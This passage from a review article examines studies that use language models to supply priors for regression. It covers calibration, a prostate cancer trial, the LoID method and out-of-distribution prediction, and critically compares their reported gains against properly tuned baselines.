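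The table shows the effect on the ten external problems where the prior had clearly helped or hurt. Each figure is the change in error relative to the strongest zero-centred prior, so negative figures are improvements.

| Problem | Trust set by the language model | Trust set by the data |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | −4.7% | −8.5% |
| Energy use of buildings | −7.4% | −1.5% |
| Istanbul stock exchange | −1.7% | −0.7% |
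| Bike sharing | −2.8% | −1.6% |
| Checking of auctions | −2.0% | +0.7% |
| Pharynx (simulated) | −2.9% | +4.4% |
| Air humidity | +17.5% | +4.3% |
| Votes per person | +8.8% | +4.7% |
| EchoMonths (simulated) | +14.1% | +8.5% |
| Pollen (simulated) | +57.4% | +1.9% |

Using the data to calibrate how much to trust the prior reduced all four harms, but lost some or all of the gain on five of the six problems where the prior had helped. In a separate test with randomly chosen true coefficients, calibration cut the increase in log-loss (a measure of error for predicted probabilities) from 15% to 4%. Both figures are relative to the zero-centred prior with a standard deviation of 1, which happened to suit the random coefficients well. Compared with a prior twice as wide, the calibrated prior did no harm.

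A simpler safeguard is to use the language model's prior only if its guesses are closer to a rough estimate from the data than zero is. This all-or-nothing rule failed on air humidity, where it accepted the harmful prior every time. A mixture of the calibrated prior and the zero-centred one, each weighted by how well it predicts the data, was safer. On the external problems, the mixture was at most 7.5% worse than the best strategy Zou and Liu compared, while the all-or-nothing rule was up to 13.9% worse.

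### Saving patients in a clinical trial

Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?*. They predicted how many adverse events, such as side effects, each patient would have in a prostate cancer trial with 468 patients at 125 sites. They used two language models, Llama 3.3 and the medical model MedGemma, to set the prior for two numbers that describe how the rate of events varies between sites, and compared this with a published prior based on earlier trials.

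Arai and colleagues tested priors from 12 combinations of language model, prompt and randomness setting. Five did better than the published prior, one tied and six did worse, although Arai and colleagues state that all the language models' priors beat it. The best scored −3.842, against −3.963 for the published prior (higher is better), a difference much smaller than the variation between different parts of the data.

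They then gave the best combination data from fewer patients. With 80% of the training patients it scored −4.093, slightly above the −4.103 that the published prior scored with all of them, and they conclude that the trial could have used 66 fewer patients. But they tested the published prior only on the full data. With the language model's prior, the score was almost the same for 80% and 100% of the patients, so the last 66 added almost nothing, and the published prior might have done as well without them. The data also came only from the trial's control group, so the experiment can't show how many patients a trial needs to detect a treatment effect.

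### Training data from the wrong population

A language model's general knowledge could be more useful when the training data leave out part of the population. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, created such gaps in 15 data sets by removing certain groups from the training data, then tested on the whole population. Their method, LoID, doesn't ask for numbers. It gives the language model an unfinished sentence such as "The impact of age on income is" and reads off the probabilities that the next word is "positive" or "negative". The guess for the coefficient is

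log(probability of "positive" / probability of "negative")

averaged over ten phrasings, and the variation between phrasings gives the standard deviation. If "positive" is three times as likely as "negative", the guess is 1.1. This measures how strongly the model favours a direction, which isn't the same as the size of the effect. A small effect that everyone agrees on could get a large coefficient.

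LoID beat an ordinary regression on 13 of the 15 data sets. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues report that it closed an average of 42% of the gap between training on the incomplete data and training on representative data, but this average counts data sets where LoID widened the gap as zero. LoID widened the gap by 131% on a bank's marketing data, and including such losses lowers the average to about 34%. By the same calculation, the zero-centred prior with a standard deviation of 1 closes about 11%, so LoID still had a real advantage over it. But this simple prior won on three data sets, including one about a power plant, where it closed 99.5% of the gap while LoID closed 1%.

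Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, used a stronger rival. They trained on one population and tested on another, for example on heart patients from different groups of hospitals. Their regression minimises

error on the labels + (λ/2) × squared distance of the coefficients from the guesses

and they choose λ, the strength of the pull, by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data and checks the predictions on it. The rival was ordinary shrinkage towards zero. The language models' priors helped on four of five data sets and reduced the mean squared error by up to 7.9%. That is about 4% in root mean squared error, so the largest gain is similar in size to those in Zou and Liu's audit.

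Langseth and colleagues also ran the control that exposed the random marks in visual question answering, moving the guesses to the wrong inputs or flipping their signs at random. They found that the benefit depended on the content of the guesses. But on three data sets the priors helped just as much on new cases from the training population, so they were improving shrinkage in general rather than correcting for the change of population. Cross-validation avoided the worst priors but could not reliably find the best. It also can't check whether a guess suits the new population, because all the held-out cases come from the old one.

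The choice of baseline therefore explains much of the disagreement between these studies. The gains were largest over ordinary regression or a zero-centred prior of fixed width. When the baseline's regularisation strength was fitted to the data, the gains were mostly a few per cent, and on some problems the language model's prior made results worse.

### What a person can still add

Local knowledge is the clearest candidate for something a human adviser can supply that a language model may lack. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues trace LoID's failures to relationships specific to one marketing campaign, one city's bicycles or one power plant. For the power plant, the language model correctly favoured the general rule that turbines produce less power in hot weather, but the size of the effect depends on the equipment. An engineer at the plant, or anyone with unpublished measurements, might know how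 large the effect is.

People can also add what they know to the prompt. Capstick and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo that earlier infections, waking at night and frequent bathroom use all point to a urinary infection. This improved accuracy only slightly because the model's prior already had the direction of these effects right. Added facts helped much more on the invented equation, about which the model had no information. When the prompt said only that the relationship was linear, GPT-3.5-turbo made up coefficients with small standard deviations, and the regression did worse than with the uninformative prior. Adding the true effect of one of the three inputs to the prompt cut the squared error about a hundredfold.

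A person may also make different mistakes from a language model. By the averaging formula, adding a second language model whose errors have a correlation of 0.95 with the first's reduces the squared error by 2.5%, while adding an equally accurate person with independent errors halves it. A person with twice the squared error would still cut it by a third if the two guesses were weighted optimally. But experts may share some of the models' errors, because they learn from much of the same literature and may also describe each input's effect in isolation. None of these studies measured how strongly human and model errors are correlated. Consulting a language model before answering also removes much of the expert's independence.

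According to Capstick and colleagues, Selby and colleagues (2025) compared priors from four language models with priors obtained from human experts through a standard interview procedure, and the two kinds differed markedly. Langseth and colleagues cite a survival analysis in which language models' priors were judged preferable to those of experts. Neither Capstick and colleagues nor Langseth and colleagues report how accurate the same regression was with each adviser's prior, or how either compared with shrinkage fitted to the data.
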